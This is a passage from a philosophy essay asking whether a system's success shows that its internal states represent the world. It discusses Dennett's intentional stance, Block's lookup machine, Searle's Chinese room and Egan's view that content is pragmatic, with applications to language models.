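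This approach suits researchers who want to know why a network fails at its current job. A chatbot that learned to predict text may now have the job of answering factual questions, and what matters to its users is whether its states are accurate enough for that. (What such states are about is a further dispute. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a version of Millikan's theory to the lists of numbers that stand for words in some networks and argues that they describe the contexts in which the words appear.)

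But deployment functions come from people's intentions, so the content they provide is derived, like a map's, and they could support the aboutness claim only in that sense. They also make content change with use. Suppose one hospital uses the cancer network to find tumours, while another discovers that it gives odd scores to badly stained slides and uses it only to find those. The same state in the same file could then be about tumours in one hospital and about staining in the other, just as state Q in the drinks machine was supposed to detect a different coin once the machine moved to Panama.

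## The view that predictable rational behaviour is enough for intentionality

Teleosemantic theories base aboutness on a system's history and on what its internal states do, whereas Daniel Dennett starts from behaviour alone. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that if we can reliably predict what a system will do, across many cases, by treating it as a rational agent, then it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". A system that keeps making sensible choices is easy to predict this way, because we only have to work out what would be sensible. So if Dennett is right, we can infer the aboutness claim directly from success, without first showing that the system's internal states encode its domain.

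### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he calls stances.

- **The physical stance.** We work out what will happen from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting the effect of leaving a pot on the burner too long.
- **The design stance.** We ignore the physical details and assume that a thing will do what its design is for. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken.
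- **The intentional stance.** We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's intentional stance comes with rules for attributing beliefs. By default, we attribute to an agent every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion, and even this usually relies on true beliefs, for example that a trustworthy friend said so. It follows that believers are mostly right. The argument from success is an attempt to infer accurate internal states from good results, whereas Dennett makes accuracy part of the method for finding out what a system believes.

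The method rarely gives exact predictions. In a typical chess position, we can't use it to predict which move a good player will make, but we can use it to narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

One worry is that we could treat anything as a rational agent. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, we can use the intentional stance to predict things that we could not practically have worked out otherwise.

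### What the Martians miss

This reply seems to make belief depend on our ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it believes the room is cold. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who understand people just as well and can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, and asked whether we would have any beliefs from their point of view.

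Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move as he dials the phone. But countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone to her husband. He is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation that includes the braking that prevents a crash five miles away. The human had none of this information, so the human's correct prediction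 looks like magic to the Martian.

The example supports the view that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but not how well it works. It is less clear that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, and critics such as John Searle and Ned Block deny it.

### Enriching a thermostat

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but he admits that this credits it with too much, because it has no concept of heat. If someone connected the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank, and with other connections it could control the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes some quantity is too low and that a certain action will raise it.

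Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the windows for draughts. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else, such as regulating a water tank, which has no occupants to see or hear. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, though others are still possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

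This account plausibly explains why richer systems have more definite contents. The drinks machine's state Q could be about American quarters or quarter-balboas because so little connected the machine to the world. But on this account, real representation doesn't begin at any particular point. Even the simple thermostat has a very undemanding kind of representation, and people differ from it only in degree, though enormously.

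The account also reverses the usual order of explanation, in which we first find representations inside a system and then decide that it has beliefs. Here we first find that the intentional stance works, and then try to interpret some of the system's internal states as representations. A state is a representation because of its role in controlling the behaviour of a system that we can predict from that stance.

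Dennett partly accepts the objection that representations identified by a system's success can't also explain that success. He says the intentional stance works on people because evolution designed us to be rational, but this does not explain how our brains manage it. A popular explanation is that the brain contains a "language of thought", with a sentence-like state for each belief. The case for it resembles Poldrack's storage argument. The argument is that adding 10% more inputs to a system can make its design many times more complicated, so the brain must use a compact and flexible system of representation, and language is the only one we know. Dennett thinks some version of this hypothesis will probably turn out to be true, but not inevitably. He notes that every model of a language of thought proposed by the time he wrote had run into the same explosion of complexity.

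### Real patterns

Dennett says that the Martians miss a real pattern, so he must explain what makes a pattern real. His explanation in *Real Patterns* (1991) is based on compression. He prints frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and lets random noise change some of the dots. We could send someone an exact copy of a frame by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the frame takes fewer bits than this list, even if no one has thought of that description.

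Suppose noise has changed nine dots. We can send the rule "ten black, ten white, repeat" and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits. If noise has changed a quarter of the dots, such a list would take 2,250 bits, but a more efficient code could identify the exceptions in about 725. If each dot has an even chance of being changed, the rule saves no bits on average, so there is no longer a pattern.

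On this view, beliefs and desires are real because describing people in terms of them lets us predict behaviour with far less work, though with some errors. For example, anyone can predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick at them, but it would be hopelessly difficult to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so an arrangement of perhaps ten trillion cells could play chess. Someone could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell repeatedly. But a person who realised that it was playing chess could make a good guess at its next move by looking for the best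 move.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that such patterns in behaviour are evidence of belief only if structures in the brain form a matching pattern. Dennett replies that many small processes, none of which resembles a line of reasoning, could together produce behaviour that looks reasoned. Evolution and learning favour good design, and a bird's wing can conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. This is a serious challenge to premise 3, because if Dennett is right, a system could reliably do what a rational agent with accurate beliefs would do without any part of it corresponding to a particular belief.

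Dennett's view faces a difficulty when two good interpretations of a person conflict. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a fairly simple account of Ella's beliefs and desires that predicts her behaviour much better than chance. Their predictions sometimes conflict, even about whether she will take her own life, and each attributes the failures of their own account to noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs. He considers such cases practically negligible for people, because any interpretation has to fit so much behaviour. Still, this indeterminacy is much harder to accept about Ella than about what a frog's visual system represents.

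### The two black boxes

Dennett (1992) uses a fable in *Two Black Boxes* to argue that some regularities make no sense until we describe them in terms of truth and belief. Two boxes are connected by a wire. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Each press sends 10,000 ones and zeros down the wire, in a different string each time.

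Scientists open the boxes and find an ordinary computer in each. They can trace every step from a particular string to its light, but they can't discover what the strings that turn on the red light have in common. They can't predict which light a new string will turn on without working through everything the second computer would do. When they alter a string slightly, an amber light nearly always comes on instead.

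The two builders then explain that each of them had filled a computer with facts about the world. Button *a* makes the first computer send an English sentence that is true according to its database, and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second computer checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can produce a new red string by writing a true sentence, such as "Whales don't fly", in the standard computer code for English text.

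Dennett accepts that there must also be some description of the red strings purely in terms of ones and zeros, since the boxes are only machines, but it would be far too complicated to state or use. The description in terms of truth is also imperfect, because some of the "facts" in the databases were wrong. It is more accurate to describe red strings as sentences that the second box "believes", most of which are true.

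The fable is strong evidence that we sometimes need to talk about truth to explain what a machine does. It is weaker evidence that behaviour is *enough* for belief, because the explanation depends on the boxes containing two databases with much the same contents. The builders also supplied those contents, so one could argue that the boxes have only derived intentionality. Dennett has the builders reply that if they had hidden in the boxes and checked the sentences themselves, everyone would have agreed that truth was what mattered. He adds that a builder's brain is a machine too, and that its responses to the strings must also have some hopelessly complicated physical description.

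### Beliefs from consistent choices

Decision theorists have a more exact way of inferring beliefs from behaviour. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem supplies probabilities and a utility function, which we can read as the agent's beliefs and desires respectively.

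Suppose Maria can win a prize by betting either on rain tomorrow or on a random draw from tickets numbered 1 to 100. She would rather bet on rain than on the numbers 1 to 30, but would rather bet on 1 to 32 than on rain. We can infer that she gives rain a probability between 0.30 and 0.32. With enough choices of this kind, we can determine her beliefs and desires together, provided we already know how to describe the possible outcomes. This partly answers the objection that success semantics has one equation and two unknowns, belief and desire.

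Maria's beliefs need not be true, and Richens and colleagues note that we may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random. For example, it behaves as an agent might if it didn't care what happened. (Savage's own conditions exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything.) An agent doesn't need a world model to act at random, so being able to attribute one to it does not show that it has learned anything. They add that Savage's theorem requires preferences between all the available options, whereas a policy reveals only the agent's first choice. They also say that most current AI systems are not consistent enough to meet the theorem's conditions. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 introduction to the field, suggests that competition may over time favour agents that do fit a description of this kind, even if nobody designed them to.

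McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how easy such interpretations are to find. They interpret a system by imagining an environment it might believe it is in and a goal it might have there. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of reaching the goal. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, for instance one with an impossible goal, which makes all behaviour equally good. If a system never acts randomly, there is even an interpretation on which its behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. For example, a toy car that always turns left could be interpreted as having the goal of always turning left.

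So the mere possibility of a rational interpretation can't separate believers from other things. Dennett avoids this problem by requiring that the interpretation help us predict, but this requirement is hard to make exact. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead requires that a system's physical workings be consistent with the interpretation. This condition is easier to state mathematically, but it drops the comparison between predictions that ruled out the lectern.

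### A thermostat that believes it is succeeding

Virgo and colleagues connect this kind of interpretation to success. Their theorem concerns any system that keeps itself and its surroundings within a "good set", meaning the conditions that count as success. For a thermostat, the good set might be all the conditions in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C.

Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. After each minute, the thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is 21°C or lower, turns it off if it is 23°C or higher, and changes nothing at 22°C. If the room starts at 21°C with the heater on, it warms to 22°C and then 23°C, the heater goes off, and the room cools to 22°C and then 21°C, where the cycle begins again.

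Virgo and colleagues call this cycle a regulating set, which is a set of conditions inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. We get the thermostat's "beliefs" by listing the temperatures that occur with each of its states. It believes that the room is at 21°C or 22°C when the heater is on, and at 22°C or 23°C when the heater is off.

These beliefs also change as they should. Suppose the thermostat believes that the room is at 21°C or 22°C and heats it for a minute. The temperature must now be 22°C or 23°C. If the sensor then shows that it is at least 23°C, it must be 23°C. The heater goes off, and the thermostat believes that the room is at 22°C or 23°C. This belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but it isn't wrong, and the theorem lets a system forget details it does not need.

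The theorem holds for any deterministic system that changes in discrete steps. Such a system has a regulating set, and so counts as a good regulator, exactly when we can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is currently met. Unlike the internal model principle, the theorem covers an ordinary thermostat that lets the temperature vary.

The beliefs belong partly to the observer, however. Instead of the cycle, we could have chosen the largest regulating set, which contains every starting point from which the room stays within range:

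| Heater | Belief based on the cycle | Belief based on the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 21–22°C | 19–24°C |
| Off | 22–23°C | 20–25°C |

Both columns satisfy the theorem, and nothing in the thermostat makes one correct rather than the other. The observer also decides what counts as the system and its goal. Even the environment can be imaginary. If the same mechanism could control a pump, we could use the theorem to interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about centimetres of water while it was still on a living-room wall.

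The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. If the door stays where people want it, we can interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the right positions, and this belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would get a much richer interpretation, since their state depends on what the detective learns.

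This deals sensibly with apparent counterexamples, but it means the theorem does not establish even the information claim, since the doorstop, like the putter fixed at one angle, never varies. The thermostat does satisfy both the information claim and the use claim, but we know this from its wiring, and its success alone would not have shown it.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways we can interpret as rational, a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls "interpretationism". Goldstein and Levinstein apply both this view and its main rival, representationalism, to language models. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right role in producing behaviour.

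Interpretationists face one difficulty in that a language model only produces text, which may seem too limited to count as action. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation of this behaviour is that the agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants to fix it.

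They see several complications. A user sets the agent's goals, the agent may remember nothing from one session to the next, and its training may have given it a patchwork of habits rather than a unified set of aims. The first seems weak, because employees also get many of their goals from other people. Lack of memory isn't decisive either, since someone who forgot each day's work overnight would still have had beliefs during the day.

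A bigger problem is that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change how a model behaves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model says something false after reading such a description, it may be hard to tell whether the model has changed its mind, is playing a role or is trying to deceive someone.

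Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess wants to win even if the same model wanted to write a good poem an hour earlier. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The first reply fits Dennett's test quite well, provided the conversation is long enough to contain plenty of behaviour to predict. The second risks repeating the mistake about the lectern. Almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please somebody, so this goal explains little unless we can use it to predict what the chatbot will write.

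Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but think representationalists will find it easier to answer, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. Instability matters to representationalists too, since a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not function as a belief.

### Predictions about new situations

The intentional stance is also popular among people who worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In 2021, jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* defended it as an account of what it means to be an agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it can't support predictions of catastrophe. Even if treating a system as a rational agent has predicted its behaviour in every situation so far, none of those situations involved human extinction. Past success therefore doesn't show that the method will still work when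 it predicts that the system will cause extinction. Shah thinks we need other evidence, such as how the system works inside or what kinds of solution its training favours.

The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Suppose two robots have always driven to their charger when their batteries were low. One tracks the charger, while the other heads for a bright lamp that has always stood beside it. So far, we could have predicted both robots' behaviour perfectly by assuming that each wants to recharge and believes the charger is where it is. If someone moves the lamp across the room, this prediction will fail for the second robot, and we could not have foreseen the failure from its past behaviour.

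Dennett could say that the second robot never had a belief about the charger, because a reliably predictable system must also be predictable in situations that haven't come up. This protects his definition of a believer but makes a good record weaker evidence that a system meets it. jbkjr similarly replied to Shah that we should demand an interpretation that keeps working in new situations, but conceded that finding one requires further assumptions about the processes that produce the behaviour. Shah agreed. So even if predictable behaviour is all there is to belief, we may have to look inside a system to find out how predictable it will be.

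## The objection that attributing intentionality only describes behaviour

Some critics of Dennett's view think that even if we knew a system would behave like a rational believer in every possible situation, its internal states might still not be about anything. Calling it a believer would then only describe its behaviour. These critics disagree about what such a system would lack, and therefore about what evidence would satisfy them.

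### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour-long conversation on any subject. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing all those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

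The machine would reply as sensibly as a person to whatever the judge typed, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It can make a clever pun only because one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well Jones plays.

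In 1983 Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given each possible history and whatever is now affecting the senses. The body walks and talks normally, but Peacocke considers it a marionette, with no beliefs or desires. The problem is that the computer only looks things up, not that it is far away, since a person whose brain controlled their body from Mars would presumably still have beliefs.

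Block is writing about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, but his example is also a problem for any view on which behaviour is enough for belief. Defenders of such a view can insist that the machine and the marionette do have beliefs, though few people find this attractive.

### Why no trained network is such a table

A better reply is that no real system could work this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible 20-word prompts. Large language models have perhaps 10^12 parameters; Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, mentions an estimate of 1.7 trillion for GPT-4. Even if each of 10^12 parameters could store a million complete answers, the resulting table would cover only one prompt in 10^76.

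Most of those prompts are gibberish, so a table could leave them out. Block discusses a more generous calculation, which starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. The calculation then uses an arbitrary figure of 10^15 for how many of them make sense.

| What the table has to cover | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| One sensible 20-word sentence | 10^15 |
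| Two such sentences in a row | 10^30 |
| Any 20-word prompt | 10^94 |
| An hour's conversation of 100 sensible sentences | 10^1,500 |

Poldrack's example of the cat showed that even one photograph has too many possible versions to store in a table. The marionette would need a far larger table, because it has to respond to long sequences of images.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If a thing could behave intelligently without being intelligent, the definition is wrong, even if nobody could ever build that thing. This is a fair defence of his conclusion. But the argument from success is about explaining what real systems do, and a lookup table is not a serious explanation of how any large language model holds a conversation.

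But ruling out a table does not rule out a bundle of shortcuts. Block himself suggests that a machine that only had to converse as well as most people could combine a smaller table with a "bag of tricks". His example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. That one rule covers every sentence containing the word, so it takes almost no storage. The program had only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

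Researchers have found a trick of this kind inside a trained network. Grzankowski describes a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million parameters. The researchers investigated how the model completes sentences like one that mentions John and Mary going shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a mechanism that in effect identifies the names, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

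This rule is far more compact than a table. With 1,000 first names there are almost a million ways to fill the two roles, and the rule handles all of them. But nothing in the rule concerns giving. In "When John asked for the milk that John had bought, Mary gave it to", the right answer is "John", but the rule on its own would produce "Mary". Grzankowski calls this a "dumb process", which seems a little harsh, since the mechanism does keep track of which names have already appeared, though not of who gave what to whom.

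Block has another example, which the size reply does not address. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot move accordingly. It needs no enormous table because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent, since it would only be calculating the paths of particles.

The simulation is a much less convincing example than the lookup machine. If a state of the person's brain tracks a coffee cup and guides their hand towards it, the simulation contains a corresponding state that guides the robot's hand. The use claim would therefore be true of the simulation. Anyone who denies that the simulation's states are about the cup needs a different reason from the one that applied to the lookup table.

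### What tests of behaviour can settle

Grzankowski argues that tests of behaviour alone can't show whether a language model is intelligent. His main target is a 2023 study by researchers at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks modelled partly on psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think that the child's brain is doing roughly what an adult's brain does, because we know a lot about brains and how they evolved. We have similar background knowledge about a crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. We have no such knowledge about a language model, which has also been trained on a large part of the internet.

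How two systems work internally can matter even if they always give the same answers. Grzankowski imagines two mortgage models that both reject every Hispanic applicant. One represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. The other relies on a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly. A bank should use neither, but he thinks only the first implements bigotry.

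Still, behavioural tests can reveal more than this suggests. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Investigators varied the conditions and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Without examining his brain, they discovered that he was responding to tiny, unintentional cues.

They could do so because someone had thought of cues as a possible explanation and designed a test to expose them. A large network might rely on thousands of shortcuts, many of them hard for people to imagine. Harder tests rule out more of these, and models have improved enormously since 2023, but a high score rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed the test. Someone who objects that behaviour doesn't reveal what is inside a network should therefore accept evidence from inside it. If researchers traced how a network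 produces its answers and found that it uses states that track the domain, they would have answered this objection.

### Water that wants to run downhill

John Searle would not accept even that evidence. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person finds the matching shapes in the rulebook, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers in Chinese. But the person doesn't understand any of the conversation. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, because it too handles symbols only by their shape. He concludes that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

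In later work, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty person really wants water, while a dry lawn that we call thirsty only behaves *as if* it wanted water. As-if intentionality is therefore not a kind of intentionality. It differs from the derived intentionality of a map, which really is about a town because people use it that way. Searle argued that if a useful description were enough for real intentionality, we would have to say that water wants to run downhill, since it behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

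Dennett can handle this example. Suppose water collects behind a ridge one metre high, with a long slope on the other side. A rational agent that wanted to reach the bottom would climb over the ridge, but the water stays where it is. So treating water as an agent gives the wrong prediction. A chess computer, by contrast, will give up a piece now to win the game later. But this reply only shows that water fails Dennett's test. Searle thinks that things that pass the test can also have mere as-if intentionality, and his reason is the Chinese room.

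The most common response to the Chinese room is the systems reply. The person in the room is part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the scratch paper. Even if the person doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system might, just as a brain can understand English though none of its neurons does. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

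This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands, which is doubtful. Part of the brain monitors how salty the blood is and adjusts how much water the kidneys retain, but nobody can report the salt level by thinking about it. Similarly, someone who had memorised the rulebook might write a joke in Chinese that they could explain perfectly in Chinese, by following the rules, but not in English. The person and the system seem to have separate sets of states, and what is true of one set need not be true of the other. Searle has not shown that the system's states don't involve understanding, though this does not prove that they do.

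At this point the dispute depends on whether intentionality requires consciousness. We are confident that the person doesn't understand Chinese because we can imagine being in their place and *experiencing* no understanding. This is good evidence that conscious understanding is missing. But if intentionality doesn't require consciousness, the system might still have states that are about something. Searle later argued that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

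De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, rejects consciousness as a requirement because people solve many problems, such as steering a car through traffic, without being conscious of how they do it. He also cites experiments by Lackner and Garrett, who played a different message into each of a listener's ears and asked the listener to attend to only one. The ignored message still affected how listeners interpreted ambiguous sentences in the other ear. De Sousa says the ignored message was inaccessible to consciousness, but Searle could reply that listeners would have become conscious of it if they had switched their attention. So the experiments are strong evidence against requiring a state to be conscious, but weaker evidence against requiring only that it could become conscious.

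De Sousa agrees with Searle that a thermostat has no intentionality of its own, because its purpose comes from the people who made it, and that making it more complex would not give it any. He thinks intrinsic representation requires an evolutionary history. But he adds that Searle's complaint would lose its force against a machine that had to discover its own categories, guided only by very general values, because no person would have supplied those categories. The Othello network fits neither case neatly, because its training corrected every prediction it made about the next move but never supplied the categories of board, square or colour.

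Searle grants that the system behaves perfectly and that its program is as sophisticated as we like, so no evidence about how well it behaves or how sophisticated its program is could change his mind. He allows that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, including the power to produce conscious states, but there is no agreed test for those powers. People who side with Searle can consistently accept the information and use claims about a network and reject only the aboutness claim.

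### Following a rule and merely obeying it

A different objection is that content does not help explain what a system does. Grzankowski recounts an example from Fred Dretske, in which a soprano sings a word that means "love" and the note shatters a glass. The same sound would have shattered the glass whatever the word meant. The states of a network might be similar. Each layer responds to the numbers it receives from the previous layer, and would respond the same way if those numbers were about something else or about nothing.

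It is easy to read too much into how a thing behaves. De Sousa points out that a falling stone conforms perfectly to the laws of motion but doesn't know calculus. A cook who has memorised a recipe and can explain each step, on the other hand, does know the rules being followed. Cyclists are somewhere in between. To stay upright, they have to make the curvature of their path proportional to the angle at which they are off balance, divided by the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and those who do can't use it while riding.

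A precise number can describe how a system behaves without being stored anywhere in it. De Sousa borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter of a computer that slows to a crawl when about 35 people use it at once. The limit results from the computer's whole design, so nobody can raise it by finding the number 35 in memory and changing it to 60. Richens and colleagues' method recovers a probability from an agent's choices, and that probability could also result from the agent's whole design without being stored anywhere in the agent.

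### The job of a representation

William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, thinks that cognitive scientists have made this mistake on a large scale. (He is not Frank Ramsey, who wrote about the chicken.) If biologists say that an organ contains a pump, they should be able to explain how it moves something. If it only absorbs a chemical, it isn't a pump. Similarly, anyone who says that a system contains a representation should explain how some state does the job of representing. William Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

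We need to explain what job a state does as a representation, as well as what gives it its content. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but someone could understand this without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. A compass does its job with the help of a person who reads it. There is no reader inside a brain or a network, so we need to know what the job consists of there.

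William Ramsey argues that many so-called representations in neural networks and neuroscience are "mere causal relays". In a smoke alarm, for example, smoke weakens an electric current, and the weaker current sets off a siren. We can explain this as one event triggering another, without saying that the current represents smoke. If relays counted as representations, there would be representations almost everywhere. One well-known definition implies that a cold beer represents a person's last meal, because the beer's effect on the body depends on what they have eaten.

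William Ramsey thinks that some internal states meet the challenge, particularly those that work like parts of a map or a model. Suppose a robot has an internal plan of a building and works out a route on it before moving. The robot uses the plan much as a person uses a paper map. Ramsey would therefore accept evidence that a system uses an internal structure as a stand-in for its domain. The use claim alone is too weak for him, because evidence that some state responds to the domain and affects behaviour would not be enough, since that is also true of the current in the smoke alarm.

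Dretske replies to the worry about the soprano that what a state indicates may explain why the system's parts are connected as they are, even if it plays no part in the chain of events each time the system acts. For example, an engineer connects a thermostat's metal strip to the heater *because* the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Learning can also establish such connections. If an animal benefits from reaching out when a certain brain state occurs, because that state indicates fruit, learning strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. Grzankowski suggests that training can do the same in a neural network. William Ramsey objects that the result could still be a relay, and that Dretske has explained why the relay is there but not why we should call it a representation.

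### Content as a gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, argues that the real explanation comes from the mathematics. One of her two examples from cognitive science is a theory of how people reach for things. According to this theory, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, subtracts one from the other, and turns the difference into movements of the joints.

Suppose the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (40, 60), in centimetres. The difference is (30, 40), so the hand has to move 50 centimetres. A sailor whose ship is 10 kilometres east and 20 north of its home port could do the same calculation to reach treasure 40 east and 60 north of the port, and the course would again be (30, 40). For Egan, the mechanism in itself subtracts vectors, and it would do so in any body or environment. When we say that its states represent a hand and a cup, we add an "intentional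 gloss", which helps us see how the subtraction solves the problem we are interested in.

She supports this with a story about a visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism's states vary with shadows, and this helps creatures there to see. A textbook for Earth would describe the states as representing edges, while one for both planets might describe them as representing "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. The mechanism is the same in every case, and Egan thinks our choice between these descriptions depends on which is most useful to readers.

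*Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) makes the same criticism of Shea's theory. Shea says the state that makes a frog snap at a fly represents nutritious flying objects, because the state's correlation with them explains the frog's success most directly. Egan replies that the state's correlations with flies and with small dark things are just as real, and that the frog exploits them just as much. She says we prefer the explanation that mentions food because it is simpler and clearer *to us*.

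This seems right about "fly" and "food", which Shea's theory may not be able to separate. It is less persuasive about "small dark thing". If frogs had caught small dark things that weren't nutritious, they would have starved, whereas nutritious things of another colour would have fed them just as well. That difference doesn't depend on which explanations we prefer. Egan could answer that it matters only because we have chosen to explain how frogs get food, and Shea would reply that natural selection favoured frogs for getting food long before anyone wanted to explain it.

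The best argument for content is still Shea's argument that content explains success. Nerve signals and muscle contractions can explain why the hand moved 50 centimetres, but not why it ended up around a cup. To explain that, we have to mention that a brain state matched the cup's position. If the person puts on prism glasses, the state no longer matches, and the hand misses.

Egan agrees that we have to mention the match, but she denies that we need to call it representation. On her view, we can just say that the state normally corresponds to the cup's position and that today it doesn't. Shea replies in his book that this objection concedes everything he needs and leaves only a dispute about a word, but Egan insists that the disagreement is real.

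I think she is right about that, because the two explanations treat error differently. A correlation can explain why the hand missed the cup, but not why missing it was a *mistake* rather than another movement. Egan holds that the miss is a mistake only relative to the ability we set out to explain, while Shea holds that the system's own history makes it a mistake, whether or not anyone is interested in explaining it. So the question is whether systems have tasks independently of the people who study them.

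More experiments on mechanisms will not answer this question by themselves. Egan accepts that the internal states are real and that behaviour depends on them, so she can accept the use claim in full. To change her mind, someone would have to find an explanation that fails without content, or a relation between a state and the world that picks out a single content without relying on our interests. The exact formula that measured a network's errors in training may not provide such a relation, even though it was applied before anyone tried to interpret the network's states, because people chose the formula and it usually scored only the network's outputs.

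## The view that success can come without internal representation

Shea and Egan disagree about whether a state that matches the world should be called a representation, but both accept that such states exist and help systems succeed. A more radical view rejects premise 3. It holds that a system can do well because of how its body and senses are connected to its surroundings, with nothing inside it that stands for those surroundings.

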